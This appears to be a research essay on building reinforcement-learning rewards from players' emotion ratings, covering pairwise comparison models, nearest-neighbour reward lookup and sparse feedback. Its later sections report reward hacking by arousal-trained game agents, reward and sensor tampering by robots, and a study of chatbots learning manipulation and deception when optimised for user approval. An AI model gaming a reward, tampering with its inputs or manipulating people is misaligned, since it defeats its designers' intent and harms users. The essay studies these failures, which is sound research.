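Suppose a player rated the cellar of a horror game above the hall, and both start with a score of 0. The model gives the cellar a 50% chance of being rated higher, and the loss is 0.69. Training raises the cellar's score and lowers the hall's. At 0.5 and −0.5, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. A neural network usually calculates the scores from features of each moment, such as the number of enemies nearby, so it can also score moments that nobody compared. An agent can then receive the score as its reward. Developers train chatbots in much the same way, using replies instead of moments.

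The basic formula cannot represent "unchanged", a common label in emotion traces, so Moon and colleagues added two cut-points, at −1 and 1, to the difference between two scores. If the later window scores 2 points higher, their model predicts a rise with 73% probability, no change with 22% and a fall with 5%. They fixed the cut-points in advance, which sets the unit of the scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead learns its cut-points and scores together, from people's answers about how strongly they prefer one reply to another, and finds this joint learning essential for capturing the strength of preferences.

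### Do ranking models predict emotion better?

The early evidence favoured ranking, though less clearly than the papers suggest. In *A Study on Affect Model Validity*, Melhart, Sfikas and colleagues (2018) used heart rate and skin conductance to predict people's arousal ratings for short videos in two public datasets, DEAP and AMIGOS. Classifiers sorted the videos into high and low arousal, while ranking models predicted which of two consecutive videos had the higher rating. When tested on people left out of the training data, the best ranking models were right 73% of the time on DEAP and 74% on AMIGOS, compared with 50% and 53% for always giving the most common answer. The classifiers did at most about one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer.

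Classifiers and ranking models are trained for different tasks, so the study also tested how well each model ordered all the videos for one participant held back from each collection. The score was Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an unrelated one. On DEAP, the ranking models averaged 0.17 to 0.19 and the classifiers 0.14 to 0.15. On AMIGOS, the classifiers were level or slightly ahead, at 0.13 to 0.15 against 0.10 to 0.13. The paper concludes that its hypothesis was validated, but this fairer comparison used two participants and gave mixed results.

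*PREFAB* contains a better-matched test. Moon and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, one to predict arousal values and the other to predict their order, and used both to find the turning points in players' traces. The ranking network did better in all nine AGAIN games. The other network's predictions fluctuated during long flat stretches, which produced false turning points. However, finding turning points suits a model trained on changes, and Moon's team concedes that the ranking network's predicted curve may look less like the player's overall trace. That matters for a reward function, because an agent that collects reward at every moment depends on the whole curve.

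*Learning to Predict Performance-induced Emotion Differences in Classical Piano Music* (2026) reports a substantial improvement over simple regression after adding a term for the order of the examples, but its model still learned from the rating values too. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, changes beat levels on unlimited traces but not on every measure for limited ones. Information about order therefore often helps a model learn, but these studies give little reason to discard the amounts.

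### Where the zero and the spacing come from

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of them leaves every probability the same. When an agent's episodes vary in length, the constant added can determine whether the agent finishes early or keeps going, as with min-max scaling.

The spacing between scores comes from people's inconsistency. Suppose a player compares rooms many times and finds the corridor scarier than the hall in three comparisons out of four. The best fit puts the two scores log 3, or 1.10, apart. If the player finds the cellar scarier than the corridor nine times out of ten, the gap is log 9, or 2.20, exactly twice as large. That ratio comes only from how often the player's answers changed, since the player never reported the size of either difference. If the player finds the cellar scarier every time, no finite gap is large enough, so training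 keeps pushing the scores apart until some other limit stops it. This problem is severe for emotion traces because each pair of windows in a session has only one label.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons reveal how far apart rewards are if people make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Error-free comparisons can reveal only the order of the rewards, so a perfectly consistent judge may be less informative than a fallible one. Order is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one door leads to the corridor and another leads to the hall or the cellar with equal probability. If the fear scores are 0 for the hall, 1 for the corridor and 1.5 for the cellar, an agent seeking fear should choose the corridor, since the other door averages 0.75.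 If the cellar scores 3 instead, the other door averages 1.5 and becomes the better choice, though the order of the rooms is the same.

The result also depends on the assumed form of the errors. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) lists models that replace the Bradley–Terry curve with one based on the normal distribution. Suppose people order one pair of moments the same way 99 times in 100, and another pair the same way three times in four. Under Bradley–Terry, the first pair is 4.2 times as far apart as the second. With the normal curve, it is 3.4 times as far apart.

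A more consistent rater also gets a larger scale. Suppose one player picks the cellar over the hall as more frightening 95% of the time, and another does so 73% of the time. Fitting a model to each player puts the rooms 2.9 apart for the first and 1.0 apart for the second. The first player may be more frightened of the cellar, or may answer more carefully. Some models include a consistency for each person, γ, which multiplies the difference between the scores. But a γ of 3 with a gap of 1 predicts the same answers as a γ of 1 with a gap of 3. These models separate the two by assuming that everyone shares the same underlying scores, which is reasonable for a question with a right answer but not for how frightening a cellar is.

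### Pooling brings the problem back

Researchers often fit one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's comparisons. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that choosing between two items reveals subtler differences than scoring one, but that the usual methods treat all raters as equally reliable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out the underlying assumption that annotators deviate from a shared true value, with the same spread for everyone.

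*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the case where people want different things, so that the pooled model describes a "mythical" user who may resemble nobody. In its analysis, each person's utility for an option lies between 0 and 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose the option they prefer.

Suppose β is 10, and 60% of players prefer level A by 0.3, while 40% prefer level B by 0.9. The first group picks A about 95% of the time, and the second nearly always picks B. A wins 57% of all comparisons, so the pooled model gives it the higher score, but B has the higher average utility because its supporters' preference is three times as strong. Once people almost always choose the same option, a stronger preference barely changes their choices. With β at 1, the same players choose much more erratically, and B wins 54% of the comparisons.

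Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can be severe. If each person makes only one comparison and β is 10, in some cases no method can achieve more than 20% of the best possible average utility. When β is 1, the limit is 92%. The standard way of training chatbots on comparisons can do much worse than these limits when the new model has to stay close to the original one. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats head to head, achieves the best possible guarantee.

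Even these results assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. These assumptions put people on a common scale, much as rescaling their ratings does.

A partial correction is to estimate how each person uses the rating scale. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) collected clinicians' ratings of possible answers to mental healthcare questions and fitted an offset and a slope for each clinician. With this adjustment, the answer preferred by the question's author was always among the top three of five, whereas the model without it ranked that answer last at least once. Treating a steep slope as a rating habit is reasonable for clinical questions, but in an emotion trace it could also come from strong feelings, and the correction would remove their effect too.

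### Rewarding each rise

A designer could reward the direction of change instead of scoring the feelings, giving +1 whenever the feeling rises and −1 whenever it falls. This avoids having to choose a unit or a zero. But an agent adds up its rewards, and the sum of these rewards does not measure how much the feeling has changed. The table shows two traces under three rules.

| Reward at each step | Changes of +1, +1, +1, −5 | Changes of +1, +1, +1, −3 |
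|---|---|---|
| +1 for a rise, −1 for a fall | +2 | +2 |
| 1 for a rise, 0 for a fall | 3 | 3 |
| The actual change | −2 | 0 |

In the first trace, counting directions gives +2 although the feeling has fallen by 2. The second trace ends where it began, so an agent could repeat it and get +2 each time. Under either of the first two rules, an agent gets the most reward by raising the feeling in many small steps and letting it drop in a single step. The reward in the Affectively Framework by Barthet and colleagues resembled the second rule.

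Limiting the size of changes opens a milder version of the same loophole. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards an agent for progress on household tasks in a text-based simulation, but caps each gain or loss at 0.3. The agent can therefore lose 0.3 by undoing a finished part of the task, then gain 0.6 by repairing it in smaller steps. In 57,600 attempts during training, however, it broke and repaired something in only 1.2% to 1.5% of cases, and on average the cap removed slightly more reward than it added. Whether an agent exploits such a loophole depends on how easy the cycle is to find and repeat.

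Capping can also change what an agent pursues. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes an agent that played the arcade game Time Pilot with the full score as its reward. It quickly shot a mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. An agent with capped rewards shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership. Likewise, an agent that gets the same reward for every rise in arousal has no reason to prefer a real fright to mild interest.

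If the reward is the sum of the actual changes in feeling, a cycle that returns to its starting level earns nothing, because without discounting the total is the final feeling minus the first. But this also means that nothing in between affects the total. Ten dull minutes with a fright in the last second earn as much as ten gripping minutes that start and end at the same levels. Measuring the actual changes also requires knowing their size, when the designer was trying to use only the order of feelings.

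Comparing moments that are further apart recovers some of the lost information without using amounts. If the first trace starts at 0, its levels are 0, 1, 2, 3 and −2. Neighbouring pairs show only that the last moment was below the fourth. Comparing every pair also shows that the last moment was below the first, and a model trained on all the pairs will give the last moment the lowest score. This works only if the player used the cursor the same way throughout the session, but people's point of reference may shift as they play.

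### Learning without a numerical reward

An agent can also learn from comparisons without a reward function. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) starts eight attempts at a task from the same state. At chosen times, a judge compares every pair of attempts still running and decides which went better from that point on. Each action's score is the average of its attempt's results, with a win counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. An action whose attempt beats five others, ties with one and loses to one scores 4/7, or about 0.57, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it.

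Using only the order of outcomes removes one scaling problem completely, because stretching or squeezing the judge's scale changes nothing if the order stays the same. In most of Yu's experiments, a program produced the comparisons from the task's hidden score. On a simulated moon landing, the agent averaged 262 points, compared with 235 for a standard algorithm that saw the score and 205 for a standard algorithm trained on a reward model fitted to the same kind of comparisons. But on a task with a running robot, the agent got 1,481, while the standard algorithm with the full score got 4,488. Adding a network that estimated how promising each state was raised the agent's result to 2,196.

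The method ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In Yu's example, an agent chooses between an action that always earns 0 and one that earns 1 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise. The second action loses 1.1 on average, but the agent learns to prefer it because it gives the better result in nine comparisons out of ten. A horror game trained this way could favour a scene that is slightly better on nine occasions out of ten but causes a panic attack on the tenth.

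Errors in the comparisons matter less when they fall mostly on near-equal pairs. Such errors hardly changed the moon-landing score in Yu's tests, whereas reversing about a quarter of the labels at random cut it from 262 to 70. The version with the added network still scored 259 with the random errors. These results are encouraging for learning from feelings, because people probably waver most over moments that felt much the same, but they are less encouraging for raters who answer at random.

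In a harder test with a real judge, Yu asked a language model to compare landings and added a requirement to finish on the left half of the pad. The agents learned this requirement, and 99% of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left. But only 27% of all attempts landed successfully, compared with 92% when the comparisons were error-free. Early in training nearly every attempt crashed, and the judge could do little better than guess which of two similar crashes to prefer. An agent learning from emotions could get stuck in the same way if everything it does at first is equally boring.

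Yu's experiments don't involve emotions, and applying the method to emotions would raise two further difficulties, the first of which is the number of comparisons. Comparing all pairs at every tenth step preserved performance on the moon-landing task, but it still requires up to 700,000 comparisons over two million training steps. Making that many would take about 3,500 hours at the pace of the people who compared driving clips for Zhuang and colleagues.

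The second problem is that the method needs an order of whole stretches of experience, which an order of single moments doesn't supply. Knowing that the cellar is scarier than the corridor, and the corridor scarier than the hall, doesn't settle whether the hall and the cellar together are scarier in total than two visits to the corridor. So a program can't work out the comparisons from existing traces unless the traces measure amounts of feeling. People could compare the stretches directly, but their judgements may then depend mainly on the most intense moment and the end.

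### Anchors and comparisons within one person

Agreed reference points can set the parts of a scale that comparisons don't determine. *UtilityBench* (2026) uses comparisons to estimate how large the penalty for a wrong answer to each of its test questions should be. It sets the penalty for the median question at 2, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, and the other penalties then range from 0.07 to 105. The 2 is a convention, inspired by research in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. A different choice would change how readily a model should guess.

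Asking people to compare a scene with stopping would give emotional rewards a more meaningful zero. In the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons can determine the zero partly because they include comparisons with an empty sequence, in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. A player who would rather continue than stop is giving the scene a positive value, which the designer couldn't learn from arousal.

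Choices between gambles could show how far apart the values are without relying on people's errors. If a player is indifferent between a certain trip to the corridor and an even chance of the hall or the cellar, the corridor's value lies halfway between the other two. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete set of such preferences fixes the rewards closely enough to determine the best policy, even when outcomes depend on chance. However, the method measures what players would choose, which may differ from how intensely they felt, and it requires them to think consistently about probabilities. Each player's values also have their own scale, so the method can't show whether the cellar frightens one player more than another.

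Comparing each person only with themselves avoids that question. A studio could have every player try two versions of a level, in random order, and ask which was more tense. If 70 out of 100 choose the second version, the studio learns that most of them found it more tense, without putting any two players on one scale. If the studio then chooses that version because of the 70%, it gives each player one vote, however strong their feelings are. That may be acceptable for choosing between two finished levels, but an agent that makes thousands of small decisions would need many more votes, including on situations that none of the players has seen.

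## What reward does the agent get in situations no person has annotated?

In each training run, a rally-driving agent at Malta took 12.5 million actions, or about 870 hours of driving. The human players' ratings covered at most 3.6 hours. For nearly everything the agent did, the program therefore had to use a rating from a player who had done something at least slightly different.

### How the lookup works

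State matching first describes every moment with the same features, such as speed, score and distance to a rival, then measures how far the agent's current moment is from each recorded human one. The Malta studies use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between feature values. For example, if the agent has a speed of 0.6 and a track position of 0.5, and a player had 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

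The Endless agent used only the nearest moment, so one odd rating could decide its reward. Later versions average the five nearest, and in the Affectively environments Barthet and colleagues weight each neighbour by the inverse of its distance:

h = Σ(yₖ / dₖ) / Σ(1 / dₖ)

Here yₖ is the value from neighbour k and dₖ is its distance from the agent. Suppose one neighbour is rated 0.9 at a distance of 1 and another is rated 0.2 at a distance of 4. The weights are 1 and 0.25, so h is (0.9 + 0.05) / 1.25 = 0.76. If the same neighbours are at distances of 101 and 104, their weights are almost equal and h is about 0.56. That is an ordinary arousal value, and nothing about it shows that the neighbours are too far away to be a useful match. Only the ratio of the distances matters, so distances of 100 and 400 give 0.76 again.

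A distant match can even produce a higher reward than a close one. When all the neighbours are far away, h is close to their unweighted average, which is often near the middle of the scale. The average traces that the rally agents had to match were also near the middle. With a target of 0.5, the similarity reward is about 0.89 for the distant match and 0.55 for the close one.

This may partly explain why random driving scored so well in Barthet and Liapis's study of player types. The random driver barely moved and was off the road 98% of the time, compared with 11% to 25% for the four groups of players. The lookup always returns a number, even though few people can have rated similar driving.

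### Why a good match may not exist

The simplest reason some situations go unannotated is that there are too few people. The rally recordings contain up to 480 quarter-second moments per player, or about 50,000 in all. But neighbouring moments in a session are nearly identical, so the recordings cover far fewer than 50,000 distinct situations, all on one track.

Data cleaning can make the gaps larger. The Affectively environments and the racetrack designer both discard pairs of windows in which arousal hardly changed, so the lookup can return only a rise or a fall, even when the agent is on a dull straight. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* keeps only pairs in which arousal changed by more than 0.15.

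That cut may explain an odd result in the same study. Among skilled players, one group's average arousal climbed steadily through the race, while another's jumped at the start and then slowly sank. But on random tracks, the predicted arousal agreed with a falling target 89% of the time for the first group and with a rising target 90% of the time for the second. The paper attributes the differences between groups to their emotional habits and to the simulated driver's limited skill. However, slow changes rarely reach 0.15 in three seconds, so the cut would remove most of the first group's climb and most of the second group's decline, leaving mainly the first group's sharp falls and the second group's opening jump.

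More recordings won't help if the features leave out what mattered emotionally. Two drivers may have the same speed and position, but one is about to pass a rival after chasing them for a whole lap. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) studies a similar problem in robots. In its example, a robot has learned from demonstrations to pack a paintbrush and then encounters new objects. If it matches by appearance, it picks a dish scrubber, and if it matches by name, it picks a toothbrush. The person wanted art supplies, so the right match was modelling clay.

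Their system uses a language model to infer the purpose of the demonstrations, then matches new objects to old ones by that purpose. In simulated tests with over 50 unfamiliar objects, it beat the next best method at predicting which of two movements a person would prefer, by about 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones. The methods that match objects by appearance or name made many mistakes even when the team used the right answers to choose the best possible cut-off for rejecting poor matches, because a cut-off doesn't change how those methods measure similarity.

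Barthet and colleagues also warn that in a game with random events, the agent would often reach states with no clear neighbour in the recordings. For example, if each of three rivals could be in any of the rally track's 19 segments, there would be 6,859 arrangements for every position of the player's own car. The team avoided this problem by making both games deterministic.

A skilled agent can also reach situations that the data doesn't cover. Endless keeps getting faster, but returns to its default speed after a collision. An agent that never collided would spend the second minute at speeds that few players, if any, had reached. An agent can also do well in a game while playing differently from people. One rally agent in the player-type study passed all 16 checkpoints but was crashing into something 15% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the players.

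### What the matched moment leaves out

A situation may match an annotated one on every feature and still feel different to the player. The racetrack study suggests that the skilled players whose arousal sank had got used to the course after their first lap. The same loop at the same speed was presumably less thrilling the third time. A player who expects the loop may also feel tense before reaching it, and a player who only wants to explore may not care about being overtaken.

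Melhart and colleagues cite evidence that ratings trail events by roughly one to three seconds. Unless researchers correct for this delay, a lookup over quarter-second moments will pair a crash with the rating for the calm before it.

Designers can add some history to the features. The Affectively lookup compares two consecutive three-second windows, so it covers the last six seconds. But every added feature makes close matches rarer. If a match has to fall in the same tenth of the range on every feature, and the features vary evenly and independently, matching on one feature leaves 5,000 of the 50,000 rally moments, and matching on five leaves an average of 0.5. Real features are correlated, so the loss is less drastic, but a lookup that included a player's history, goals and expectations would need far more players.

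### Rewards that arrive too seldom

An agent can also go without feedback in situations that many people have rated. In the Affectively environments, the program calculates arousal once every three seconds and gives an arousal reward of 0 at every step in between. An agent that acts four times a second therefore gets one calculated reward every 12 actions, regardless of what has just happened in the game. If the third of those actions sends the car into a wall, the calculated reward arrives nine actions later.

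The zeros are ambiguous too, because a step with no reading earns the same arousal reward as a unanimous fall among the neighbours.

Barthet and colleagues call this sparsity a major limitation and think it may confuse agents, especially those that also receive a game reward. They suggest repeating the last value until the next one arrives, or using a moving window. In the example above, repeating the value would multiply the total arousal reward by 12, changing its balance with the game reward. A moving window would give a new value at every step, but the program would have to search the recordings 12 times as often. Successive windows would also share 11 of their 12 quarter-seconds, so it would still be hard to tell which action led to the reward.

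### Does agreement between neighbours mean a good match?

One way to detect a bad match is to check whether the neighbours agree. The racetrack study treats a vote near 0 or 1 as a confident prediction, and one of the rally rewards was lower when the five neighbours' ratings were more spread out. This penalty reduced the average spread as intended, to 0.12 from 0.14 for the agent trained without it.

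But the spread measures how much the neighbours' ratings differ from one another, not how far the neighbours are from the agent. Five moments at a distance of 100 that all show rising arousal give a vote of 1, while five at a distance of 0.1 that split three to two give about 0.6, even though the closer moments are much better evidence. The five moments could even be consecutive quarter-seconds of one player's session, which would nearly always agree.

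The rally results also suggest that the spread is a poor way to detect when an agent is somewhere players seldom went. It averaged 0.17 for the random driver, which got stuck in such places, and also 0.17 for the agent that maximised its score and passed 12 checkpoints.

A better warning would depend on which situations people have labelled. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, use a cautious reward of this kind:

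cautious reward = max(0, estimated reward − ασ)

σ = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ = λI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ

φ is the list of features of the present situation, the sum runs over all the labelled situations, and α and λ are positive constants. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight in Go-Blend.) The ratings themselves don't appear in σ, so agreement can't make it smaller.

Suppose there are two features, one for driving on the road and one for being in the air, and λ is 1. People have labelled 99 situations on the road and none in the air. Then σ is 0.1 on the road and 1 in the air. If α is 0.5 and the estimated reward is 0.8 in both places, the cautious reward is 0.75 on the road and 0.3 in the air.

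The guarantee behind this formula assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, which is doubtful for feelings. A designer who used the formula with an arousal-matching agent would have to subtract the penalty from the reward. Subtracting the penalty from the borrowed arousal would only make unfamiliar moments seem calm, and might bring them closer to the target.

### Predicting, refusing and grouping

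A surrogate model can combine patterns from many players, so it depends less on any single match. Melhart and colleagues trained one for each AGAIN game to predict whether arousal would rise or fall between three-second windows, and tested it on players left out of its training data. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 82.5% across the games, compared with 50% for guessing. These players were in familiar situations, so the test doesn't show how accurate the models would be in situations that only an agent reaches.

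Such a model gives no more warning than a lookup does when a situation is unlike any that people annotated. Melhart's team used random forests, which combine many decision trees. A tree sorts cases by rules such as "speed above 0.8", so a car going twice as fast as any player's would end up on the same branch as the fastest player's car.

Some evidence suggests that an imperfect reward model can be good enough. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained reward models for a simulated robot arm using a small number of human annotations together with unlabelled data. The models made errors but still produced useful policies. However, the arm learned from a fixed log of past behaviour, while the Malta agents search freely and can reach situations very different from any in the recordings.

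The program could instead leave a situation unscored when its nearest neighbour is too far away. A designer could set the limit by measuring how far each player's moments are from the closest moment in anybody else's session, then rejecting agent moments that are further away than, say, 95% of those. *GIFT* gives a bound on the error from borrowing a reward. If the reward changes smoothly with similarity, the error is at most L(1 − K) per step, where K is the similarity of the match, from 0 to 1, and L is how steeply the reward can change. With L at 2, a similarity of 0.95 limits the error to 0.1, while a similarity of 0.5 allows an error of 1, the whole length of a 0-to-1 scale. L may be large for feelings, because an obstacle coming into view changes the features slightly but the player's arousal a lot. Amin and colleagues can mark a new object as irrelevant, but their system doesn't yet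 abstain when its estimate is uncertain.

When the program refuses to score a situation, it still has to give the agent some reward. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which also trained agents on recorded data, found that giving all unlabelled data a reward of zero often worked surprisingly well, although it biases the reward. Zero encourages an agent to stay in annotated situations if its rewards there are positive, but to leave them if those rewards are negative. If the program instead leaves unscored moments out of the average, an agent could make one excellent match and then spend the rest of the race in unscored situations, which can't lower its average.

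*SEABO* (2024) finds the expert's recorded step nearest to the agent's and computes the reward from the distance between them. On its own, this would reward copying people's behaviour and ignore what they felt, but a designer could use it to shrink a borrowed emotional reward as the distance grows. Any rule that keeps agents close to the recordings has a drawback for game testing, because a studio also wants its testers to find strange situations that nobody planned.

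In the player-type study, Barthet and Liapis drew each agent's neighbours, whose ratings it borrows, only from the group of players it was imitating. This avoids assigning a beginner's panic to an expert-like agent, but the smallest group has only 19 people to search. It also assumes that the agent plays like its group. The agent that matched only the experts' arousal was crashing 16% of the time, compared with 6% for the experts, so the program often had to look for a match among people who had seldom been in that situation. The problem would be worst early in training, when every agent drives badly.

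These groups reflect how people drove, so they can still mix people who felt very differently. The racetrack study grouped players by arousal as well as score, which is how it found the two kinds of skilled player. For the rally game, Barthet and colleagues suggest a milder approach that would count similarity in overall performance towards the match between two players. Everyone would remain available for matching, but the closest matches would tend to come from players of similar ability.

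### Annotating what the agent does

The most direct remedy is to collect new ratings where the agent actually goes. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) explains why more ratings of old behaviour may not be enough. It concerns models that score the steps of a solution by how likely they are to lead to a right answer, which depends partly on who continues from there. The paper divides the error of such a score into two parts:

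total error = (score − truth for the labelled behaviour) + (truth for the labelled behaviour − truth for the new behaviour)

Suppose a surrogate predicts an arousal of 0.7 at a bend. People who drive the bend normally average 0.6, but they would average 0.3 if they drove it as the agent does. The surrogate's total error for the agent is 0.4, and more ratings of normal driving could remove only 0.1 of it.

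Annotating all 870 hours that a rally agent explores in one run would cost about $29,000 at AGAIN's rate of ten dollars for 18 minutes of play. But most of those hours repeat similar situations. The agent's archive has at most 4,800 cells, so rating three seconds of play from each cell once would cover at most four hours and cost about $130. The real cost would be higher, because short clips take longer to set up and several people would need to rate each one.

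Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva propose a way to choose which situations to label first. After each label, their program refits the cautious reward, retrains the agent and picks a situation that is both uncertain and likely to lead somewhere the agent currently values. It uses both criteria because uncertainty alone could waste labels on situations no good policy would visit, and the agent's current values could be wrong. On several tasks, agents trained this way performed nearly as well as agents trained with every reward labelled. Those labels were exact rewards, whereas a new person's emotion ratings would first need to be put on the same scale as the old ones.

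It is also unclear who should do the rating, since nobody was playing when the agent drove. A spectator can rate a recording of the agent, but watching a car leave the road is different from driving it. Because Go-Blend can reload any situation in its archive, a studio could have people take over from there and rate their own play afterwards, though they would not have experienced the minute of driving that led up to it. With either method, the studio would have to collect ratings again after retraining, because the new rewards may lead the agent into different situations.

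## What happens when a system maximises the emotional signal?

Even if people had rated every situation an agent could reach, the agent might still do something nobody wanted, because it would look for whatever earned the most reward. Barthet and colleagues saw this in the Affectively Framework when they trained agents on three AGAIN games: Pirates, in which a character runs and jumps through a level collecting coins; Heist, a first-person shooter; and Solid Rally.

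In each game, one agent learned only from an arousal reward, one only from a game reward, and one from an equal blend of the two. The arousal reward was set every three seconds using the five most similar moments in players' recordings. It ranged from 0, if arousal fell in all five, to 1, if it rose in all five. The game reward combined points with some guidance, such as a small bonus in Pirates for moving right. Each agent trained for one million time steps and then played 30 evaluation runs.

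The table gives each game score as a share of the maximum, next to the average arousal reward.

| | Pirates: score | Pirates: arousal | Heist: score | Heist: arousal | Solid Rally: score | Solid Rally: arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Game reward only | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
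| Equal blend | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Arousal only | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

The agents trained only on arousal beat people on arousal in every game but scored zero in every run. Barthet and colleagues observed that these agents quickly found a high-arousal area near the start and stayed there.

In Pirates, players reported large rises in arousal at the start of the game. Each player went through that moment once and moved on. An agent that stays there keeps matching the same moments, so it collects the reward for the same rise every three seconds. A two-minute session has about 40 readings, and a player whose arousal rose at 34 of them would get an average of roughly 0.86, but a real person who stood at the start for that long would presumably get bored.

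This reward already used ordinal labels, which recorded only whether arousal had risen or fallen, so the failure did not come from treating players' ratings as amounts. Such labels avoid errors of scale, but they don't show that a rise people felt once would not happen again.

Barthet and colleagues call the reward deceptive and expect an algorithm that encourages exploration, such as Go-Explore, to do better. More exploration might not help an agent rewarded only for arousal. People who played the games averaged about 0.50 on arousal, so a more thorough search might only find a place where standing still earns more reward. Even random agents scored higher on arousal than people did in two of the games, because the agents got stuck and generated the same values repeatedly.

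### Three games, three results from one blend

The blended agents gave equal weight to both rewards, and the result was different in each game.

In Pirates, the agent explored further into the level during its first 50 episodes and reached a score of 0.106. It then returned to the starting area and stayed largely still. Weighting the final figures equally gives 0.41 for this agent, 0.39 for the one trained on the game reward, and 0.49 for people. The agent would therefore have scored higher on this measure by playing well than by standing still, if it had learned how, and exploration might have helped. This comparison is rough because the agent trained on a step-by-step game reward, not the final score.

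In Solid Rally, the blended agent scored 0.65, well above the 0.41 of the agent trained on the game reward alone, but its arousal was no higher than that of random driving. Barthet and colleagues think the game reward overpowered the arousal reward because it gave the agent more information. That doesn't explain why the blended agent drove better than the one with no arousal reward. The gap could be luck, because the team trained only one agent for each reward. The 30 runs show how consistently each agent played, but not how much scores would vary if the agents were retrained.

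In Heist, the researchers saw a more balanced outcome. But the blended agent scored less than half as much as the agent trained on the game reward, and its arousal was about the same as in random play.

### When a reward can be hacked

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking: an agent does well on the reward it receives and badly on what its designers want. The reward it receives is a proxy for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises one and lowers the other:

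J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Suppose the designers of an agent for the game Pirates want it to score well, and they use arousal as the proxy reward. Replacing the agent trained on the game reward with the one trained on arousal raises the proxy from 0.51 to 0.86 but lowers the score from 0.28 to 0, so the proxy and the score are a hackable pair.

A proxy can leave something out and still be safe. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house in which the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. If the owner rewards it for only the attic and the bedroom, a plan that scores higher on the proxy never leaves the house dirtier than one that scores lower. If the owner rewards it for only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving things out is safe only if all of them together matter no more than any single thing the proxy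 includes. A reward based on how a conversation feels leaves out whether the advice was true, which may matter more than the feeling.

The general result is discouraging. If the agent may choose any policy, including partly random ones, a pair of rewards is safe only if both rank all policies identically or one of them never varies. But this definition of safety is strict, because a pair counts as unsafe if optimising the proxy could ever make things worse, however unlikely or small the harm.

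Reward hacking also depends on how far training moves an agent from the behaviour that made the proxy look good. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one in the situations a base policy visits. Among people who are all trying to win, rising arousal may well accompany good play, but we can infer little from that correlation about an agent that has stopped playing.

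As training continues, the true reward often rises at first and then falls while the proxy keeps climbing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that performance rises and falls in the same way when a language model uses a proxy to select its outputs at inference time. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that more optimisation will help.

### Changing the person or the sensor

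An agent can earn an emotional reward by seeking out situations where people happened to react strongly, as the Affectively agents did and as the rally driver did when it left the road. It can also change what a person feels by means the person would reject, such as flattery or a false alarm. Or it can change the sensor reading without producing the intended feeling. Skin conductance rises with sweating, so a home robot rewarded for exciting its owner could turn up the heating.

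The game agents could only seek out situations, because their rewards came from finished recordings and they could not affect the players or the annotations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains that tampering becomes possible when an agent acts in the same environment that produces its reward. The agent then has an incentive to cause any event it can that raises its reward. This applies to a robot with a camera pointed at its owner.

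Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the information the function receives. Turning up the heating would be the second kind. Skalse, Howe and colleagues mention a similar case in which a robot learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so the reward model scored it as if it had grasped the object. Everitt and colleagues also repeat a hypothesis, which they present as unproven, that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes".

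It is harder to say which ways of changing a person's feelings are wrong, since a friend who cheers someone up also changes how they feel. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences an AI can alter. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that all of them either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. For example, a system that serves a person's later wishes has an incentive to make those wishes easier to satisfy, while one that serves only their earlier wishes could not help them act on a change of mind.

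### Chatbots and approval

The clearest early evidence of manipulation comes from training on approval rather than emotion. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small, already safety-trained chatbot, to get positive ratings, similar to a thumbs-up, from simulated users.

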